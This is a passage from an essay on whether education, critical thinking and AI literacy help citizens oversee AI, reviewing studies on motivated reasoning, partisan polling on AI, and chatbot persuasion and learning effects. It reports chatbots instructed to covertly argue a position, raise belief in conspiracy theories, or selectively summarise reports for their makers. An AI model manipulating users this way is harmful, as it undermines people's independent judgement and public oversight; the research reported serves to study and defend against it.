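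Researchers have found clearer effects of education on voting, at least in the United States. In 2004 Kevin Milligan, Enrico Moretti and Philip Oreopoulos studied changes in the school-leaving age that forced some pupils to stay on, whatever their background. The extra schooling raised turnout in the United States but not in Britain. Rachel Sondheimer and Donald Green reported in 2010 that children randomly chosen for better schooling or support in three American experiments voted more often as adults. Adam Berinsky and Gabriel Lenz studied men who had gone to college to avoid the Vietnam draft and found little sign that college made them more politically active. Perhaps an extra year matters most to people who would otherwise have left school early.

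None of these studies tested lessons in critical thinking, and most measured only years of schooling. Lessons aimed at political knowledge do seem to increase it. In an experiment that Green and colleagues published in 2011, 59 American high school classes took either an ordinary civics course or one with more material on constitutional rights. Students in the second course learned more about those rights, but their support for civil liberties did not change.

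### Skin cream and gun control

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks that rational ignorance is only part of the problem. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) starts from Downs's premise that one citizen's beliefs have too little influence to affect policy, so a citizen loses nothing by being wrong about, say, climate change. But a citizen who disagrees with friends and colleagues about it can lose their trust, and sometimes even work. People therefore have more reason to agree with their group than to be right on issues that have come to mark which group a person belongs to. This would be a form of motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already favours.

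To test the idea, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a short test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, and then a table of results to interpret. Some saw a trial of a cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column. They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who did not. A larger share of the non-users recovered, so the data favour leaving the rash alone. But most users got better, and far more users than non-users did, so both of the usual shortcuts wrongly suggest that the cream works. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers to have this effect, and 59 per cent of participants across the whole experiment got the answer wrong.

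Other participants saw the same numbers with different labels. The rows were now cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns were cities where crime had fallen or risen. The experimenters also swapped the column headings for half of the people in each version, so the correct answer was sometimes that the ban reduced crime and sometimes that it increased crime.

When the data were about a skin cream, more numerate people did better, whatever their politics, and three-quarters of those in the top tenth on numeracy got the right answer. When the data were about a gun ban, only 57 per cent of that top tenth did. Numeracy helped liberal Democrats when the data showed that the ban cut crime, and conservative Republicans when the data showed that it raised crime, but it made little difference to either group when the right answer went against their politics. People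 whose side the data supported were more likely to read the table correctly than people whose side the data contradicted, by 25 percentage points among those with low numeracy scores and 45 points among those with high scores.

Kahan and colleagues suggest that people stop at the quick answer if they like it and do the arithmetic if they don't. Only numerate people can do the arithmetic, so only they can correct a wrong quick answer that goes against their side. *Where is the motivation in motivated numeracy* (2024) objects that this isn't motivated reasoning, because people who do the arithmetic do it correctly and their politics only affect whether they are motivated to start. The distinction would make little difference to oversight, since a public that checks only unwelcome claims will still miss the errors in welcome ones.

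The difference between the two gaps is 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so it could be as small as 4. The high-numeracy figure is for someone who answered seven of nine questions correctly, and only about a tenth of the sample did that well.

### Education and the size of the partisan gap

Surveys of beliefs about science give some support to Kahan. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, analysed answers from the 2006 and 2010 rounds of a large American survey. Liberals and conservatives disagreed about stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, and the gap was generally wider among people with more education, more science courses or higher scores on a test of scientific knowledge. The political gap did not widen with education on genetically modified food or nanotechnology,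 which were also controversial, probably because neither had become a party issue.

The result is weaker evidence about how people reason than about what they know. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that educated people may know better which position their party has taken, or that their confidence may grow faster than their knowledge. They leave open whether education causes the polarisation. Some of the questions were also poor measures of belief. The one on stem cells asked whether the government should pay for the research, and well-informed people with different values can disagree about that. The climate analysis included only 141 people.

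But in the same data, people who scored higher on the science test were more likely to accept the scientific consensus on evolution, the Big Bang and nanotechnology, whatever their politics.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Kahan's result became famous because it implies that teaching people to reason could make political disputes worse, but other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce it. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team that reproduced it, using Australian participants, along with six that failed and three that got mixed results. One of the six failures, *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues), found part of the original pattern among 746 people, but highly numerate people were no more politically divided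 than the rest.

Kahan had objected that earlier failed replications used samples that were too small and not typical of Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel designed to represent the whole country, and one of the original researchers agreed beforehand that it was representative enough. They used the original numbers and asked about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether it did or not. On gun control alone, the bias was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half. This is the reverse of Kahan's finding, though the difference between the halves was not quite significant.

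Some of the margins of error in the published article must be misprints, because the range given for the overall effect of numeracy does not include the estimate. That makes it harder to say how small an effect the study could have detected. Still, the study was larger and more varied than the original, and its result agrees with most of the other tests.

Brittany Shoots-Reinhard and colleagues surveyed 1,267 Americans five times between February and July 2020 and found that opinion about Covid-19 was more polarised among people with greater cognitive ability, as PsyPost reported. Yet when Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people tables of data about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, Democrats and Republicans read them equally well. Perhaps capable people become more partisan mainly through years of choosing what to read and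 whom to listen to, and much less by misreading particular evidence. If so, lessons on interpreting evidence are unlikely to make anyone more biased, but they will not change the choices that cause most of the polarisation.

### Too little thought

Psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that people believe false news more from laziness than from bias. Rand was also on the team that failed to reproduce Kahan's result. In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), they gave 3,446 people true and false news headlines, along with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. People who did well on the puzzles were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when a false headline flattered their own party. Kahan's theory would predict that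 they'd be better at convincing themselves that such a headline was true.

In a 2021 experiment, Pennycook, Rand and several colleagues asked some people whether headlines were accurate and others whether they would share them. People called true headlines accurate about 56 percentage points more often than false ones, and headlines that fit their politics 10 points more often than those that didn't. When asked about sharing, they chose true headlines 6 points more often than false ones, and headlines that fit their politics 19 points more often. Most participants could evidently judge whether headlines were accurate, but did not do so unless asked.

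This fits Downs well, since thinking takes effort and rarely benefits the thinker. It also suggests that a population could pass a critical thinking test and still oversee AI badly. However, pausing to think is often enough to make a false headline look implausible, but it seldom settles the disagreements that matter in AI. Anthropic and METR, for example, give the same risk rating for different reasons, and a reader has to do much more than pause to compare those reasons.

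### Has AI become a partisan subject?

Kahan himself says that very few factual questions become tied to group identity, and that on the rest, such as whether antibiotics work, people of all parties mostly follow the evidence. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) conclude in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that bias is more likely the more closely a topic is tied to a person's identity. So the research on guns and climate applies to AI only if AI has also become tied to identity.

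American polls offer the most evidence. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*; Tech Brew (2025), which reported more Pew results; Fox News (2026); Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), on a poll by the AP-NORC research centre; and *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, which is aligned with the Democrats.

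| Per cent who | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 2025 | 51 | 50 | Pew Research Center |
| trust the US to regulate AI effectively, 2025 | 36 | 54 | Tech Brew |
| want the US to coordinate with other countries on AI, May 2026 | about 60 | about 40 | Fox News |
| think AI is developing too quickly, September 2026 | 76 | 54 | Labow |
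| want more regulation of AI, October 2026 | 74 | 61 | Navigator Research |

Majorities of both parties want more regulation of AI and think it is moving too fast. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of each party also wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. By comparison, 78 per cent of Democrats and 23 per cent of Republicans told Pew in 2022 that climate change was a major threat, a gap more than twice as large as any in the table.

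Trust in the government as a regulator depends partly on which party is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have come to doubt the government in this role more than Republicans do. One would expect that shift with a Republican in the White House, whatever people thought of AI.

Voters have not settled on which party to trust on AI either, and three polls in September 2026 gave different results. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that 42 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 40 per cent the Democrats, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a significant advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither. Trust differed widely by age, with Republicans 15 points ahead among people aged 45 to 64 and 32 points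 behind among those under 30.

But the parties are moving apart in some respects. In 2024 Democrats and Republicans viewed AI companies about equally well. By May 2026 favourable views had almost disappeared among Democrats and grown among Republicans, according to a poll reported by The Washington Times (2026). Rivalry with China divides people too. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Donald Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead.

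For now AI looks more like nanotechnology or genetically modified food than like gun control. Most partisan differences over AI concern what to do and whom to trust, and people can differ on both without misreading evidence. The change in attitudes to companies is more worrying, because most public claims about AI safety come from them. A Democrat and a Republican who read Anthropic's risk report in 2028 may each decide how closely to check it based on what they already think of the industry. If Drummond and Fischhoff are right that educated people are quicker to learn their party's position, the best-trained citizens would be among the first to learn theirs. Nobody seems to have repeated Kahan's experiment with a table of data about AI. Doing so would be cheap, and it is worth doing before the parties settle their positions.

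### Whether courses change the inclination to think

Dispositions such as curiosity and reflectiveness seem to behave differently from skill. *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing* (2017), by Kahan and colleagues, found that people who enjoyed science more for its own sake were no more polarised than others, and were readier to read a surprising article that went against their politics. *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity* reports that people with higher cognitive ability expressed more hostility to their political opponents, but people more inclined to stop and reflect did not.

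In 2016, however, Kahan and Jonathan Corbin found that Americans who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking were more divided over climate change, although other researchers have not found this. The questionnaire may partly explain this result, since most partisans probably think of themselves as open-minded.

The courses that schools run now are unlikely to change dispositions enough to matter. The Abrami team found an average effect of 0.23 on questionnaires that measure dispositions, and the Swedish students who had learned to check a post mostly did not do so. Short exercises do little better. In *Thinking about Believing*, people saw evidence against their view on human gene editing, some of them after an exercise in reflecting on their own thinking. Of those who did the exercise, 52 per cent did not change their belief at all, compared with 62 per cent of the others.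 The researchers had deliberately picked a topic that was not strongly partisan.

Changing people's incentives seems to work better. In four experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues, published in 2023, 3,364 Americans judged whether political headlines were true, and some earned small payments for correct answers. The payments cut partisan bias by about 30 per cent, mostly because people became more willing to believe true news that suited the other side. They had not learned anything new, so they must have already had some ability they weren't using. Governments are unlikely to pay voters to read risk reports carefully, but a seat on a citizens' panel gives people a comparable reason to get the answer right.

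No study of critical thinking courses seems to have measured whether graduates look for flaws in evidence they welcome, which is the habit oversight most needs. Researchers could test this by giving trained and untrained people the same badly designed study and counting how many in each group notice the flaws. Half of each group would read a version whose conclusion favours their own side, and the other half a version that favours the opposing side.

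## Does AI itself weaken or strengthen citizens' judgement?

Many people who want to judge a claim about AI will ask a chatbot, and the company that makes the chatbot may also have made the claim. A chatbot could harm people's judgement by swaying their opinions, or by doing so much of their thinking that they get out of practice. It could also help by explaining documents they would otherwise never open. Researchers have tested all of these effects, though almost never with claims about AI.

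### How persuasive chatbots are

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. People recruited online rated one of ten British policy proposals, chatted by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI model. The table shows how much more their agreement rose than that of people who chatted about a neutral topic.

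| Persuader | Extra rise in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics and researched them on paid time. Before a second attempt, 43 of them spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by a point or so, which could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI increased donations more than three times as much as canvassers did, though the canvassers' firm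 had raised money for the charity for years.

AI seems to win by supplying more information, the strategy that an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had found most effective. The models wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. An AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When the AI was held to human speed and length, that fell to about 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

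A habit of checking claims would have been hard to apply, because looking up all 37 during a 14-minute conversation would have left about 23 seconds for each. But when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Those participants talked about politics because researchers paid them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who used a chatbot mostly for their own purposes. They recruited voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to different versions for another eight weeks. One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular,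 unconditional payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. They chose this policy partly because people in the AI industry have taken an interest in it as a response to job losses, so a company might plausibly want to promote it. At the end, some people with the ordinary version had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

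The covert effect was small for two reasons, which a simple product separates:

$$\text{average effect} = \text{share reached} \times \text{effect on those reached} \approx 0.51 \times 0.068 \approx 0.034$$

Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, the secret instructions increased the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side at least once by only 51 percentage points. Those it reached moved by about 0.068, a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation, presumably because a sentence or two in a chat about household budgets is a weak argument. People also noticed, rating the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did, and they were less willing to keep using it.

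A company that dropped hints about AI regulation into chats about other things would therefore probably achieve little. People who ask a chatbot directly about AI are more exposed to its influence. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot, which told some of them only that social media is good for mental health and gave others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect had faded about nine weeks later. The most durable change was in users' beliefs about what scientists think. Eight weeks on, those who had heard the one-sided case were still less likely to say that scientists agree social media is harmful. This is worrying because citizens who cannot judge the research on AI risk have to rely on their impression of what scientists think.

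### Whether education or AI knowledge protected anyone

We cannot tell from either of the two large studies whether critical thinking helps people resist AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat human persuaders in 45 of 49 subgroups, but they give no separate result for education or reasoning skill in the main text of their article. AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). This is modest support for the view that knowledge of the subject matters, but it does not show how far AI moved the more knowledgeable people's views in total. Velez and colleagues recorded their participants' education but do not say in their article whether it made a difference.

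*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a brief lesson about AI in a smaller experiment. Some participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training, predicting the next word and choosing the answers that human raters would prefer. Others watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 then dealt with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, pressed them for money without naming any cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The odds of giving in were 42 per cent lower among those who had taken the lesson. If half of untrained people gave in, about 37 per cent of trained people would. The result was only just statistically significant, and participants knew that they would not really lose any money. Neither level of education nor self-reported knowledge of AI predicted who gave in.

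A short warning may be enough to reduce AI's influence on people's political opinions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that developers or users can instruct chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present information selectively. Participants then talked to a chatbot that argued against their opinion on housing or another political issue. The warning cut the change in their opinions by about 48 per cent, or roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. Adding which side the chatbot would take to the warning made no further difference.

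Both results resemble those of the inoculation videos, and they raise the same doubt about whether people became more discerning or only more resistant. Every chatbot in Orchinik and Rand's experiments was trying to persuade, so resisting it was always the right response. They found no significant fall in general trust in AI, which suggests that the warning did not make people suspicious of everything. The tutorial seems to have been less selective, since it reduced giving both to the charity and to the chatbot with no cause. To measure discernment, researchers would have to let some chatbots argue honestly for things that are true. Both experiments also measured the effect within minutes.

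### What people lose when a chatbot does the work

Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing a mental task to a tool. People do it whenever they write a shopping list, usually without harm. It becomes a problem when doing the task is how people learn a skill they will need later.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which involved nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a high school in Turkey. According to The Hechinger Report, teachers reviewed a topic, and then each class practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version that gave hints but withheld answers, or only books and notes. The researchers had assigned classes to these groups at random. Pupils then took a test without help. The researchers ran four of these 90-minute sessions, each on a different topic.

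Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than the control group in practice and 17 per cent worse in the test. Those with the hint-giving version did 127 per cent better in practice and about the same as the control group in the test. The hints therefore prevented most of the harm, but pupils learned no more than they would have from their books. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not realise they had learned less. The tests came straight after practice, so they cannot show whether pupils caught up later.

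Adults show a similar pattern after a much shorter time. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, participants solved 12 problems with or without GPT-5. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used GPT-5 solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

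The gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with a chatbot could meet that requirement without being able to do fractions. In the second experiment they chose participants using a test without AI. The gap shrank, with the chatbot group solving 71 per cent of the final problems and the group without it 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The 61 per cent of chatbot users who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, solving 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. But participants who had the chatbot and ignored it solved 89 per cent, more than people who never had it. The chatbot cannot have taught them anything, so people who ignore it are probably more able or more motivated, and this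 may also explain part of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

Following a dispute like the one between Anthropic and METR takes persistence, and Liu and colleagues found signs that people lose some of it after 10 to 15 minutes of easy answers from AI. However, their participants were solving fraction problems, which are very different from AI policy questions, and they lost nothing by skipping one.

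Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for the same effect in ordinary study, using 3.2 million learning records from an online mathematics course over ten years. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that involve drawing a graph on screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, college students' time on the word problems fell by 26.9 per cent and high school students' by 31.3 per cent, while the youngest pupils' time did not change. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto conclude that students also learned less. They work for McGraw Hill, which owns the course. Their design cannot rule out every other change in those years as a cause, but it covers far more ordinary work than any laboratory experiment.

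Other widely quoted evidence is weaker. In 2025 Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking. This could equally mean that people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. A Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon survey of 319 office workers, also from 2025, relied on their own accounts of how much they thought while using AI. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found less connectivity among those who used ChatGPT. Only 18 returned for the last session, and less brain activity during a task does not show that someone has lost an ability.

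### Trials that found gains

Some trials suggest that AI can help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it under supervision, some with AI and some without. The students then took tests without help, immediately afterwards and a week later. Those who had used AI scored higher on both tests, although the gain was smaller after a week. The gain lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write for them. Students chose how to use the AI, so these two groups may have differed from the start.

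AI seems to do harm when it replaces the part of a task that people learn from, which would help explain the contrast with the Turkish trial. Pupils learn to solve equations by solving them, so a chatbot that solves them takes away the practice. Writing an essay takes up time that could go on reading about the topic, and Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI moved time from writing to reading and searching. Citizens reading a risk report learn by working out what the argument assumes and whether the evidence supports it. They still do that work if they ask a chatbot to explain what monitoring is, but not if they ask it whether Anthropic is right.

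*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that an AI tutor in British classrooms was as effective as human tutors alone at helping pupils correct their mistakes in mathematics. The trial measured only immediate learning.

Meta-analyses report much larger gains. In 2025 Ruiqi Deng and colleagues pooled more than 60 experiments with ChatGPT and found an average improvement in academic performance of about 0.7 standard deviations, more than twice the 0.30 that the Abrami team found for critical thinking courses. Joshua Weidlich and colleagues then checked whether each of those experiments had clearly described what the students did with ChatGPT, included a suitable control group, and used a test that measured learning. Few met all three conditions. If students may use ChatGPT during the final test, or if researchers grade an essay it helped to write, the score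 measures what the student and the chatbot can do together rather than what the student learned.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that the learning gains did not differ significantly by kind of test or length of course. This is some evidence against the suspicion that convenient tests explain the gains. But comparisons between small groups of studies often miss real differences, and a longer course does not necessarily mean that students were tested later.

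Unaided scores matter for oversight even if citizens will have chatbots whenever they need them. For most purposes, it makes sense to test people with the tools they will have, as with calculators. But unlike calculators, chatbots can give different answers depending on who made them, and people may use them to judge whether AI itself is safe. People who oversee AI with AI need enough skill of their own to notice when its answers are misleading, and a test that measures the two together cannot show whether they have it.

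### Knowing about AI and feeling sure

Lessons in AI literacy might supply that skill, but researchers often measure their effect by asking people how much they know. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the tutorial raised self-rated AI literacy by nearly 0.6 standard deviations. Yet people who rated themselves higher were no better at resisting the chatbot, and the change in ratings did not explain why the tutorial worked. With 274 participants, the researchers could have missed a modest link. Still, evaluators who use such questionnaires should not assume that people who rate themselves highest are the hardest to fool.

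Confidence can rise while judgement gets worse. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people logic problems from the American law school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. Participants scored about 3 points more out of 20 than people who had taken the test without it, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. This is a correlation, so it's unclear whether learning about AI makes people overconfident or confident people learn about AI. The results do suggest that a person may know how a language model predicts words and still not check its answers, so checking seems to need separate practice.

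### AI as a help with scrutiny

Chatbots can also persuade people out of mistaken beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Each then had a short conversation with a GPT-4 model instructed to argue against the theory. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop was still there two months later. A fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated all but one true. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which such dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

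This is encouraging for anyone who doubts that evidence changes minds. The chatbot could answer each person's particular reasons, which no textbook or broadcast can do. But in 2026 Costello, Pennycook, Rand and others reported that a chatbot could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as it lowered it. The good results therefore depend on who wrote the chatbot's instructions. Giving up one false belief after a conversation also doesn't necessarily make a person better at judging the next claim alone.

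Chatbots that only check facts have a mixed record. In 2024 Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed people news headlines with ChatGPT's verdict on each. ChatGPT identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was unsure. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, at the AI Security Institute, found that people who researched political questions with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the internet themselves, so for ordinary questions a chatbot seems about as good as searching.

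AI's larger promise is in helping people understand documents that hardly anyone reads. The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo gives the example of an American air pollution rule in which officials took three years to change one number. They had to process 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation, where the law asks for a "concise general statement". In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Caputo argues that governments need experts to regulate complicated technology, but that courts, elected representatives and the public then cannot follow what the experts do. AI could make the experts' work easier to follow by putting technical material into plain words, identifying the assumptions on which a decision depends, and letting outsiders ask questions about a large record.

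Caputo proposes changing the law so that agencies using AI in a decision would have to keep a file on each system, recording its purpose, tests and versions. A significant update would require a new procedure, because changing the model can amount to changing the rule. Judges would defer to agencies that had audited their AI tools against set standards. Caputo accepts that each use would need its own testing and safeguards.

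The same idea applies to a company's safety report. A chatbot reduces the time and effort needed to become informed, which Downs counts as a cost. Someone who would never read Anthropic's 186 pages might still find it worthwhile to spend ten minutes asking a chatbot about them. A good model could explain what "low" covers and compare Anthropic's reasons with METR's, the comparison the citizen in the example most needed. It could not recover the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and people would still have to choose to ask it questions.

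### A tool that belongs to the industry

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that own AI models could tilt public arguments by deciding which positions the models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to them. Users sometimes notice a tilt at once, as they did in May 2025 when the chatbot Grok began to raise a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball. They would be much less likely to notice if a summary of a safety report left out one awkward paragraph, because a reader who has not opened the report has nothing to compare the summary with.

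Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it by repeatedly asking the chatbot the same questions and watching for changes. This would work well for a sudden shift on a political issue, but less well for a slant present from the start, because there would be no answers from before the slant to compare.

Rival products offer a partial remedy. If a citizen gives Anthropic's report to chatbots from three companies and only Claude leaves out a weakness, the omission is suspicious. Competitors have good reason to point out one another's faults but much less reason to point out faults they share, and their interests largely coincide on whether governments should regulate the whole industry. Models that anyone can download and run help in one respect, because their makers cannot quietly change a copy that someone else holds.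 But they are still products of AI companies, and they may repeat one another's errors because their makers trained them on similar text.

Users can also ask a chatbot for the most serious published criticism of a report, which should lead them to METR, and for the page number of each claim, so that they can check a few against the original. These questions apply the habits of lateral reading to chatbots, but researchers have yet to test whether people who learn them judge an AI company's claims more accurately. Few voters will go to that trouble, but a newspaper, a union or a parliamentary library could run the comparison once and publish it. That would spare everyone else the work, as long as they had reason to trust whoever ran it.

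## Can people who cannot judge the evidence choose whom to trust?

Citizens can rely on newspapers and watchdogs to read safety reports for them, but they still have to choose which ones to believe. AI companies, their critics and outside evaluators all have experts who contradict one another. Philosophers have argued for four decades about whether people who cannot follow the evidence can make this choice well.

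### Why nobody can check everything

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, notes that he believes smoking causes lung cancer and relativity physics is correct, although he doesn't have the evidence for either. He struggled hopelessly with first-year calculus, so he might never be able to check the physics. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. If a physicist has good reasons for a claim, and a layperson has good reasons to think the physicist does, the layperson has good reasons to believe the claim. Otherwise people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

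He concludes that being rational sometimes means not thinking for oneself, because people who insisted on judging everything themselves would end up with crude, untested beliefs. This is awkward for anyone who teaches critical thinking. Checking the experts does not make people independent either. A patient who doubts a cardiologist can ask other doctors, but then depends on them.

Hardwig adds that a chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. In the Anthropic example, a newspaper reader relies on a journalist, who relies on METR. METR's reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal report, so the chain ends with the company whose claim is in question.

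His argument works best when a layperson knows who the experts are and the experts agree. In a footnote he admits that patients who receive conflicting medical opinions face an "often excruciating practical problem", which he leaves unsolved.

### A novice between two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers how a novice who has no reliable opinions on a subject could choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice might use five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that novices lack the expertise to use any of them well.

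Only other experts can assess many of the statements in an expert's argument, such as Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But a novice can see whether experts answer each other's objections, and Goldman thinks an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than an opponent who answers none. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since good debaters have both. Levy goes further and expects well-prepared industry advocates to outshine genuine experts who are not also skilled debaters. Chatbots have made polish an even weaker sign, because anyone can now produce a fluent rebuttal within seconds.

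**Agreement.** Counting the experts on each side seems an obvious method, but a guru with a thousand obedient followers has only one opinion to offer. Goldman makes the point with probabilities. Suppose one expert has asserted a claim and a second expert agrees. The agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

$$\frac{P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first asserts it, and it is true})}{P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first asserts it, and it is false})}$$

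If the second expert would agree 80 per cent of the time whether the claim is true or false, the agreement adds nothing. If they would agree 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 40 per cent when it is false, the agreement doubles the odds, so a claim that had an even chance of being true now has a two in three chance. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea but argues that dependent opinions sometimes do add weight, contrary to Goldman's general principle.

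The ratio helps in assessing METR. Its agreement that the risk from Anthropic's models is low is evidence only if METR would have disagreed had the risk been high. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May and again in October, which suggests it does not agree automatically. But if Anthropic's internal report had left out a serious problem, the October reviewers might well have agreed anyway, so their agreement is better evidence about Anthropic's reasoning than about its facts.

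Surveying experts does not give a clear answer to the larger question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at about 5 per cent, and between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on how the question was worded, put it at 10 per cent or more. AI has changed a great deal since then, and publishing a good paper on AI does not make someone an expert on its long-term effects.

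**Credentials.** A degree or a prize shows that other experts thought well of someone. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for the methods behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and LeCun has dismissed the idea, so a novice cannot use the award to choose between them. The award also recognises skill in building AI systems, which is different from skill in judging whether a company's staff would notice a problem and speak up.

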